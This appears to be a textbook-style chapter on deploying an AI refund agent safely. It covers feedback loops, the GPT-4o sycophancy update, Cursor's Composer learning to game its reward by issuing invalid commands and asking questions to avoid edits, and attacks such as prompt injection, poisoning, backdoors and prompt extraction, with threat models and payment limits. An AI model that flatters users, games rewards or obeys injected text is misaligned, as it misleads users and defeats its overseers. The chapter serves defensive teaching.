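A shadow run can't show how customers react. If the new version would have asked for a photograph, nobody finds out whether the customer would have sent one. The next step is a gradual release, in which the new version handles perhaps 1% of claims, then 10%, then half, then all of them. If a stage goes badly, the retailer returns to the old version. Even if the new version paid every claim at the 1% stage, it would pay out only about $4,000 a day. The retailer should assign customers to versions at random and keep each customer on the same version, so that someone refused by one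 can't try the other.

Small release stages can miss rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing during a three-day stage that covers 1% of claims. A release that reaches everybody within two weeks also finishes long before fraud results arrive for any of the claims it handled.

### Refusals that hide their own mistakes

Suppose the refund system refuses 300 claims a day, 120 of them honest, and the retailer later checks only paid claims for fraud. Unless those 120 customers appeal, the retailer will have no record that their claims were wrongly refused. If staff label every refused claim as fraudulent for the next training run, the classifier will learn to refuse more claims like those 120.

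*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty in lending and hiring. A bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them, and an employer only sees the work of people it hires.

Leaving the refused cases out of the data does not solve the problem, because the accepted borrowers are the ones an earlier model considered least risky, and testing a new model on them alone makes it look better than it is. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Fighting Sampling Bias* using an unusual set of loans that a lender had approved at random. Guessing the missing outcomes improved the models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, and raised profit by about 8% when they used it to decide how many applicants to accept.

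The retailer can also approve a random 5% of the claims it would otherwise refuse. That is 15 claims a day, of which about nine are fraudulent, so the cost is 9 × $40 = $360 a day, or about $131,000 a year. After 60 days it has 900 outcomes, enough to estimate what share of refused claims are honest to within about three percentage points. In training, each of these claims should count 20 times, because it represents 20 that the system would have refused.

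Investigating the 15 claims instead would avoid paying fraudsters, but each investigation would take as long as ten ordinary reviews, so together they would occupy about two of the fifty reviewers. Both options cost the retailer money and mainly benefit honest customers, so the retailer may need a reason other than profit to choose either.

The US Internal Revenue Service has long audited a random sample of tax returns, about 15,000 a year according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). It uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that picks out suspicious returns. The researchers used past audits to simulate other policies. When they always chose the returns likely to yield the most money, their estimates of unpaid tax were badly biased, but even a little random selection greatly reduced the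 bias. Random audits also put honest taxpayers through an almost line-by-line examination, and the agency has been cutting their number under political pressure.

### Predictions that change behaviour

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. The paper examines whether repeated retraining eventually produces a stable model, or whether each new model changes the outcomes enough that it has to be retrained again.

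Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. Retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the present model has produced:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises the average loss on D(θ_now).

A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

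ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss function curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the loss function's slope can change as the model or the data change. If ε is too large, retraining may never converge.

Take a model that consists of a single number, the estimated fraud rate among claims with a photograph. Each retraining replaces it with the rate in the latest data. If the loss is squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so retraining settles when ε is below 1. Now suppose fraudsters send fewer photographs when the classifier distrusts them, so that the true rate is 5% − ε × the estimate, or zero if that is negative:

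| Estimate | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| After one retraining | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| After two | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| After three | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| After four | 3.25% | 1.7% |
| In the long run | Settles at 3.3% | Alternates between 0% and 5% |

With the stronger response, each retraining overcorrects for the last one. The retailer might not recognise the pattern, because each swing looks like new drift and the 60-day wait for labels spreads the four retrainings over at least eight months.

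Using older data as well can help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining on data from several earlier versions converges for a broader class of problems. In the example with ε = 1.2, the estimate would settle at about 2.3% if the last two rounds of data were averaged. However, using older data also slows the reaction when fraud changes for other reasons.

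A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. The bank's prediction comes true, so retraining doesn't change the model, although a lower interest rate might have prevented the default. Perdomo and colleagues show that under suitable conditions a stable model is close to the one with the lowest prediction error, but a bank can predict defaults accurately and still cause many of them through high interest rates.

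The guarantee also depends on mathematical assumptions that many real systems violate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee no longer holds if any one of three assumptions fails. One of these, strong convexity, usually fails for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces it with a condition on the model's predictions, but requires a stricter limit on how the data may respond to the model. The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but fraudsters remember what worked before, so the same model can face different data later.

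### Patrols and the crimes they find

Some systems determine where people collect new data. Predictive policing software, for example, uses records of past crimes to direct officers to particular areas, where they record the crimes they find.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn that contains balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour, which makes the same area more likely to be chosen the next day.

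If patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, a proportionate split would send about 52% of them to the second area. In the model, the second area eventually gets all of them, because each visit there adds slightly more balls to the urn on average than a visit to the first area, and the first area loses the visits that could show how much crime it has. If the rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

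The proposed correction discards records from an area in proportion to how often the police go there. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and 100 to area B. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each but discards 82 of the 100 records. Dividing each area's count by its share of patrols would correct the imbalance without losing data. This gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 / 0.1 = 100 for B.

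Ensign and colleagues tested the urn with historical crime records from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use. When the urn split patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. With the correction, the urn approached the right split. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, for a year at a time. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs. The correction brought them closer to the right value, but they remained noisy.

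These simulations assume that officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true crime rate. If officers search one area more thoroughly, or if residents of the other distrust the police, the correction would give the wrong answer. It also can't help with an area that nobody visits, because there are no records to reweight. The retailer's investigators face the same problem if they go wherever they found fraud last month, which is another reason to choose some claims at random. They should also record each claim's chance of being selected.

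### Models trained on model output

Text written by one language model can later become training data for another. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when this continues for several generations. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write an artificial dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and so on. The models got worse at predicting the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model from generation nine produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

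Rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose one claim in 1,000 concerns an order sent in two parcels, and each model trains on 1,000 claims generated by the previous model. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no two-parcel claims. If that happens, the next model has no example to learn from, and later models can't recover these cases without outside data.

In another experiment, Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original data at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original data may not be the only reason for the smaller drop. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, finding that collapse is inevitable when artificial data fully replace real data, but not when even 1% of real data is kept.

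Researchers disagree about how well mixing real and artificial data protects against model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that errors do not grow without limit if each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the artificial share shrinks towards zero. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model can be permanently worse than one trained on real data without continuing to get worse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions of "model collapse", including any increase in error and the loss of rare cases. *Position* (2025) adds that a constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but may not be necessary.

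For the retailer, losing rare cases matters most. If staff train a new classifier on the agent's decisions, they should keep all confirmed outcomes, mark which labels came from a model, and test unusual claims separately.

Training on model output can also reinforce a habit, which is how OpenAI explains the spread of goblins in its models' answers. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the creatures also became more frequent in answers without that personality. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the model-written examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

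### The GPT-4o update

People's ratings are another source of training data, and they may reward the wrong behavior. Suppose 90% of customers whose claims the agent pays give it a thumbs-up, and 20% of those it refuses do. If it refuses 3% of claims, its approval rate is 87.9%. If it pays everybody, including fraudsters, the rate rises to 90%.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

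OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

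The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared its results with the old version's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but had no release test for it. It gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

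The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because it partly measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added as a reward. A model trained to please people is likely to score well when those people rate it. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but they did not depend on that approval.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. A slower release would have exposed fewer people while the evidence came in.

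OpenAI then changed how it reviews updates. Problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

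This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not measure how much each change contributed. The thumbs ratings may have contributed less than people usually assume. Whatever the exact cause, the promised policy of letting qualitative doubts stop a release would have mattered, because the doubts existed before the launch.

### Coding agents that learn from live use

User feedback can work well when it arrives quickly and the company watches for side effects. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, used programmers' responses to retrain the model that suggests code as they type. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the drop was mostly in unwanted suggestions.

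*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor uses responses from users to train Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. The company turns these responses into rewards, updates the model, runs its standard tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies.

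The training also produced two bad habits. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A failed task normally earned a low reward, but a discarded example wasn't scored, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The refund system is also missing outcomes, for the claims it refuses, but here training taught the model to create the gaps. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

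Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so no single conversation looked wrong. Staff noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulated test, because people who want working code will complain. That is plausible for programmers, who usually respond within an hour, although attackers could deliberately give false feedback. The argument is less reassuring for the refund system, because a customer who receives an undeserved $40 has no reason to complain. If the retailer trained its agent on customer feedback, it would need to track the share of claims the agent pays, refuses and passes to reviewers. It would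 also need to compare the agent's decisions with the findings of randomly chosen investigations that play no part in the reward.

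## What changes when someone is trying to make the system fail?

Failure rates measured on ordinary claims reflect accidental failures, but attackers search for rare failures, repeat the ones they find, and adapt when those stop working. For example, a fraudster who receives $40 they weren't owed will try again.

Suppose the refund agent has a weakness that affects one ordinary claim in 20,000. If nobody exploits it, it causes one wrong payment every two days, which costs about $20 a day. A fraud ring that discovers the weakness could send 500 such claims a day, each for $200, the most the agent pays by itself, and raise the cost to $100,000 a day.

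### Repeated attempts

The fraud ring doesn't need to know the weakness in advance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and can expect about three successes. The agent may still look secure to the retailer because it resists 99% of attempts.

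By the rule of three, the agent's error rate might still be 0.1% even after 3,000 tests without an error. At that rate, an attacker who made 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If those attempts were spread over a month, they would be only 1% of all claims.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either side. Suppose 1% of possible wordings always fool the agent and the rest never do. An attacker who keeps repeating one wording will probably get nothing, but one who varies it will need about 100 attempts on average to find a wording that works, and can then use it every time. Attackers also learn from refusals. If the agent explains that it refused a claim because the account was only three weeks old, a fraudster can wait a week. Honest customers need the same explanation, so the retailer can't simply stop giving reasons.

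The retailer can make guessing unprofitable. If a fake account costs $1 and 1% of attempts bring in $200, each attempt brings in $2 on average. If new accounts can receive at most $50 automatically, the average falls to 50 cents and guessing loses money. But this won't deter someone who expects to reuse a wording that works. Finding one would cost about $100, which two or three successful claims would repay, so the retailer also has to notice the repetition quickly.

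### Classes of exploitation

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers may want to make a system unavailable, make it serve their own purposes or obtain private information. With generative models, they may also want to get around restrictions on harmful use. The table applies the main classes of attack to the refund system:

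| Class | What the attacker does | What the retailer could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evasion | Alters a claim so that the classifier misjudges it | Money, one claim at a time |
| Data poisoning | Puts misleading examples into the training data | The accuracy of later versions of the classifier |
| Prompt injection | Gets the agent to treat the attacker's text as an instruction | Control of the agent's decisions |
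| Extraction | Uses the system's answers to learn about the model, its prompt or its data | Customers' privacy and the secrecy of its fraud checks |
| Misuse of tools | Makes the agent use its permissions for the attacker | Whatever the tools can reach |

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a document, web page or other source the model will read, and the victim is often the person using the model. If the refund agent reads documents from outside sellers, a dishonest seller could try to influence how the agent treats that seller's customers. Vassilev and colleagues describe hijacked agents mainly as a result of prompt injection, but an attacker can also gain access to a tool through a stolen employee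 account.

Poisoning is older than language models; researchers described it in 2006 for software that recognises computer worms and in 2008 for spam filters. One form, called a backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. The refund system can also be poisoned by accident. If the retailer labels every claim as honest unless somebody confirms fraud, each undiscovered false claim trains the next classifier to label similar claims as honest.

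Attackers can extract the agent's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of models and datasets. The retailer should therefore assume that fraudsters can read the prompt, and should keep passwords and details of its fraud checks out of it.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker can only use it and observe its answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface available to ordinary users. White-box tests are still useful because they show how well the system might withstand the best-informed attacker. The retailer's former employees would know more than a black-box attacker but less than a white-box one.

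Suppliers can make black-box attacks harder by limiting the number of queries or by hiding the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. But hiding the probabilities also prevents honest users from using them for cheap hourly checks for changes in a supplier's model.

Other catalogues of attacks include ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE, and the lists of the software-security group OWASP. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, argue that each existing catalogue covers only part of the subject. They rate only their framework as complete on all seven of their criteria, but the rating is less impressive because they chose the criteria themselves. Still, the framework's 19 attacker objectives and 40 techniques could be useful prompts for an analyst, as the rows of an FMEA table are.

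### A threat model for the refund system

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they want, what they can reach and how much damage they could do. The analyst begins with the assets worth protecting. For the refund system, these are the payment account (which might hold $3 million), customers' bank details, the fraud checks, the training labels and the retailer's ability to answer customers.

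The next step is to list possible attackers:

| Attacker | Incentive | Access | Path | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest customer | A free item | Messages and photographs | False evidence that the agent believes | $200 a claim |
| Fraud ring | A steady income | Thousands of accounts | Many attempts, then reuse of whatever works | The whole payment account |
| Data thief | Bank details to sell | Messages, and documents the agent reads | Prompt injection | Every record the agent can look up |
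| Vandal | Disruption | Messages | A flood of claims | Days of delay for honest customers |
| Someone with an employee's account | One large sum | Internal tools and settings | Removing the payment limits | The payment account and customers' records |

Chang and colleagues suggest questions for deciding what to test first, such as which operations and data are most critical, which threats are common in the industry and which legal duties apply. The retailer might start with the fraud ring, because it has the motive and means to keep trying.

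An attacker with the stolen employee account doesn't have to fool the model. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary attacks on computers and accounts to conventional security frameworks, so a retailer that used only their taxonomy could miss this kind of attack.

Like any list of scenarios, a threat model can be incomplete, and it goes out of date when the system changes. For example, if the retailer lets the agent change delivery addresses, a thief who wants goods instead of money has a reason to attack the agent.

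### Limits that work even when an attacker fools the model

The retailer could add a second model that screens messages for attacks. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against the agent alone and the filter misses 10% of attempts. If the two models' mistakes were independent, 0.1% of attempts would get past both. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detection model may fail in the same cases as the model it protects. If the filter misses half of the attempts that would succeed against the agent, 0.5% of all attempts get through. An attacker then needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, instead of about 3,000.

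Machine learning has no equivalent of the mathematical proofs that support some methods in cryptography. Vassilev and colleagues therefore suggest that designers assume a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. For the refund system, this means assuming that the agent approves every false claim and working out how much money it could pay out.

A limit of $200 per payment is not enough, because 5,000 false claims overnight would still take $1 million. The payment tool's daily cap of $300,000 limits the loss from an ordinary fault to about $60,000, but an attacker can cause a larger loss by submitting claims early in the day. If 1,500 false claims for $200 each arrive just after midnight, they use up the whole cap before most honest customers are awake.

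A separate cap for accounts less than a month old would help. These accounts make 5.5% of claims, so the agent normally pays them about $13,000 a day. The table shows the most that attackers with new accounts could take in a day if the retailer added each limit in turn:

| Limits in the payment tool | Largest loss in a day |
| --- | --- |
| None | $3 million, the whole payment account |
| $200 per payment | $1 million from 5,000 false claims, and more from more claims |
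| Also a $300,000 cap on all automatic payments | $300,000 |
| Also a $20,000 cap for new accounts | $20,000 |

The new-account cap would not stop attackers who hijack established accounts. They could still take up to $300,000.

A reviewer must separately approve any claim above $200. Suppose an attacker submits 100 false claims for $2,000 each and the agent accepts them all. If the reviewers reject 95, the attacker gets $10,000 instead of $200,000. But if the reviewers read only the agent's summary, which repeats the attacker's story, they might approve 60, and the attacker would get $120,000. Reviewers therefore need to see the original evidence. The $200 limit should also apply to each customer's monthly total, or an attacker could avoid review by splitting one large claim into ten small ones.

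Attackers can also stay just below a cap. On an ordinary day, they could collect about $6,800 in false refunds through new accounts without reaching the $20,000 cap. Over the 60 days before the retailer confirms the first fraud, that adds up to about $408,000. A vandal could instead use the cap to delay honest customers' refunds. On an ordinary day, 34 false claims for $200 each would bring payments up to the cap, and the remaining claims from new accounts would go to reviewers. There are at most a few hundred of these a day, so the delay should be tolerable.

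The agent must not be able to change any of these limits. A sentence in its prompt that forbids payments above $200 is useless once an attacker controls what the agent does. In the Korean column *AI & Law*, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) recommends separating permission to view data from permission to change it, and permission to draft a message from permission to send it. The refund agent could have access only to the order under discussion, so it couldn't leak every customer's bank details. The payment tool could also send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so a thief who had hijacked an account would have to steal the card as well.

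### Red teams and bug bounties

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report weaknesses. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the record of how the attack worked helps engineers fix it.

A red-team exercise that fails to break the system proves much less than one that succeeds. Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get a false claim paid and none succeeds. By the rule of three, such attempts probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but a fraud ring that made 3,000 of them could still get up to 30 false claims paid. Real fraudsters may also try something the red team never considered. Vassilev and colleagues note that evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do, and that the results may change when somebody invents a new attack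 or improves the model. Defences tested only on a fixed set of attacks generally do worse against attackers who adapt to those defences.

A bug bounty attracts more people and more ideas, but the retailer doesn't know how many attempts they make. Ten reports a year could come from fifty attempts or fifty thousand, so the retailer can't calculate a success rate from them. A year without reports could mean that the system is secure, that the reward is too small, or that few people looked. A researcher might report a weakness for $5,000 even if exploiting it could earn $20,000 a day, but a criminal probably wouldn't.

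Red teams can establish more about the payment limits than about the agent. The retailer could give the team full control over what the agent sends to the payment tool and ask them to take as much money as they can. A payment of $201 should fail every time, and so should any payment that takes the day's total above $300,000. Engineers can check these rules directly, including what happens when two payments arrive at once or the date changes. The retailer should simulate the payments and isolate the test environment, since AI developers' own security tests reached real companies in 2026.

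### Attacks that look like drift

Suppose a fraud ring submits 100 false claims a day for $199 each, and the agent pays them all. The loss is about $20,000 a day, two and a half times what the retailer normally loses to fraud. Yet the share of claims between $150 and $200 rises only from 3% to about 4%. The population stability index, calculated with one bin for claims in this range and another for all other claims, is about 0.003. With 10,000 claims in each sample, this is too large to be chance, but it is far below the customary threshold of 0.1.

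Even an analyst who notices the rise may find an innocent explanation, such as a popular new product that costs $199. The ring can also build up its claims gradually or wait until December, when the retailer expects unusual data. If the retailer compares each week with the one before, a steady attack soon looks normal. Retraining the classifier on recent claims could then make the problem worse, because most of the false ones would still be labeled honest.

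The 100 randomly chosen claims that staff investigate each day would eventually reveal the attack. Staff would find three frauds a day instead of the usual two or so. Over two weeks, that is about 42 instead of 28, enough to be suspicious, but by then the ring would have taken about $280,000.

Links between claims can provide a faster warning. Honest customers mostly act separately, while members of a fraud ring may share devices, addresses, bank accounts or photographs. Someone looking for a weakness may also submit a series of slightly different claims that are refused, followed by a run of successful ones. Tests that examine one feature at a time would miss these patterns. The retailer needs records that connect each claim with the account, the evidence and earlier attempts. It should restrict access to these records because they contain personal data.

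Another way to distinguish attackers from drift is to change a rule and watch for a reaction. The retailer could lower the automatic payment limit from $200 to $150 for a random half of accounts. Honest customers can't change what they paid for a lamp, so the amounts they claim should stay about the same. If those accounts file fewer claims just under $200 and more just under $150, somebody is probably adapting to the limit. This test could take weeks, since fraudsters may have to place new orders first, and it makes some honest customers wait longer.

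### The Binance theft

The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 spent five months preparing, according to the company's own investigation, as reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

In June, an engineer on the team that develops Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. Someone counting attempted attacks might still record this as a successful defence.

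In September they posed as a fictitious company and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, they asked the engineer to download a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October they used the engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

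By 3 November, about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, had been frozen or intercepted, and Binance promised to cover all customer losses. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies the accusation.

Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the hack. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to employees' use of AI to write software. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the infected program was a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary tool for installing software. Lee, writing the day before Binance published its findings, thought the exchange was so well defended that the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools.

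In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The other steps were familiar and didn't require an AI model: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but the point about Binance's internal AI tool is based on Binance's own account.

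The attackers may well have used AI too, but Segal's list shows that they didn't need it. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expects AI to make such thefts worse, which is compatible with Segal's view of this one.

The theft shows why the retailer needs to protect the accounts that control its payment limits. If an engineer's everyday account could raise the $300,000 cap, or an internal AI tool could do it at the engineer's request, anyone who took over the engineer's laptop could remove the cap. Requiring a second engineer's approval would help, but the Binance attackers had reached three engineers' computers, so the second approver should use a separate device. The cap also has to work automatically, because few people could respond within four minutes.

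Segal points out that an employee who suspects a job interview was fake has a reason not to report it, because that means admitting to their employer that they were looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. The promise takes almost no effort and could give the people who follow the incident playbook several more days to respond.

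### How often attacks cause losses

Nobody knows how often attacks on deployed AI systems cause losses. Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers' methods have worked under real-world conditions, with steadily growing effects, but they give no rate. Segal calls the Binance theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

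The available figures do not directly measure attacks on AI systems. Ingham (2026), in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, reports that figure from Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao. He was describing attacks on cryptocurrency businesses, some of them carried out with the help of AI. In a Cisco survey that Chang and colleagues cite, only 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. This measures confidence, which may be high at a company that has never looked for attacks.

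Binance also said that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If the October theft was the only one that succeeded, the company stopped 57 out of 58, or 98%. Even a success rate that high means little when the one failure costs $6.3 billion. Other companies can't assume they would have the same rate, because the 57 may have ranged from crude emails to attacks that took months to prepare.

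The retailer can still decide which safeguards to buy. Suppose a set of payment controls costs $50,000 a year and reduces the worst loss from $3 million to $300,000. It pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above

$50,000 / $2,700,000 ≈ 1.9% a year.

The retailer therefore only needs to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than about one in fifty. A simple daily cap would cost much less than $50,000, so it would be worth having even if the chance were far lower.

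## What should happen when something goes wrong?

An organisation has to decide in advance what starts its response, who may act, and what does the AI system's work in the meantime, because an incident can happen too quickly to make these decisions during it. The Binance thieves, for example, emptied five wallets in four minutes. Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before release, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks.

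### The parts of a plan

Most plans follow a cycle from computer security: prepare, detect, contain, repair, recover and learn. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is revision 3 of NIST's guide to security incidents, SP 800-61. When the previous revision came out in 2012, a separate team could usually finish responding to an incident within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues recommend involving the whole organisation and sharing lessons during an incident instead of waiting until it ends.

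The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) applies the same cycle to AI in CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). For the weekend when the courier's data arrive blank, a plan along these lines might contain:

| Part of the plan | Entry for the refund system |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger (a condition fixed in advance that starts the response) | More than 5% of tracking fields are blank for an hour |
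| Severity | High, because the agent may be paying without evidence |
| Authority | The manager on duty may halt payments alone |
| Evidence | An engineer copies the logs, the agent's instructions and the courier's data |
| Containment | The agent recommends payments but can't make them |
| Repair | The agent treats a blank field as "unknown" |
| Return to service | The repaired agent handles a growing share of claims |
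| Review | Staff meet within two weeks, and again after 60 days |

CoSAI suggests holding the review one to two weeks after the incident ends. The retailer needs this later meeting as well, because it won't know until then how many of the weekend's claims were fraudulent.

Severity levels determine which incident gets attention first. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, because staff are limited. Microsoft points out that false medical information is more serious than a false answer to a trivia question, even if the same model produces both. Financial loss alone is a poor measure of severity, so the retailer might respond faster to one customer's leaked bank details than to $5,000 in wrong payments.

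SP 800-61 covers only security incidents, so it does not apply to a blank tracking field. In *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), NIST staff propose separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction. In May 2026 they were still asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient.

### Graded responses

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out an early range of responses short of shutdown. They wrote for companies that offer powerful AI models online, and had catastrophes in mind, such as a model that helps somebody design a pathogen. Their five categories also suit the refund system:

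| Response | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on users | Accounts that share a bank account get no automatic payments |
| Limits on frequency | Each customer can make one claim a week |
| Limits on capabilities | The agent recommends a payment, and a reviewer makes it |
| Limits on uses | The agent no longer handles claims for electronics |
| Shutdown | Staff switch the agent off |

A company can combine these measures. The milder ones matter because managers hesitate to order a shutdown, which hurts everybody who relies on the system. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. As O'Brien and colleagues note, few other businesses depended on either by then. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products would be much harder.

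Containment can also come too late. Blocking an account doesn't help once its owner has shared a pathogen design, although wider limits may stop the next person from getting one. None of these measures works on a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer doesn't control the copies.

Developers have since used several of these responses. In 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions before restoring the previous version, and in 2026 Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and added monitors that can block an agent's actions. Microsoft describes a response in three stages. Within the first hour, staff block known bad inputs or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases, often thousands of them, and widen the restrictions. After that, they repair the model or its filters, which can take much longer.

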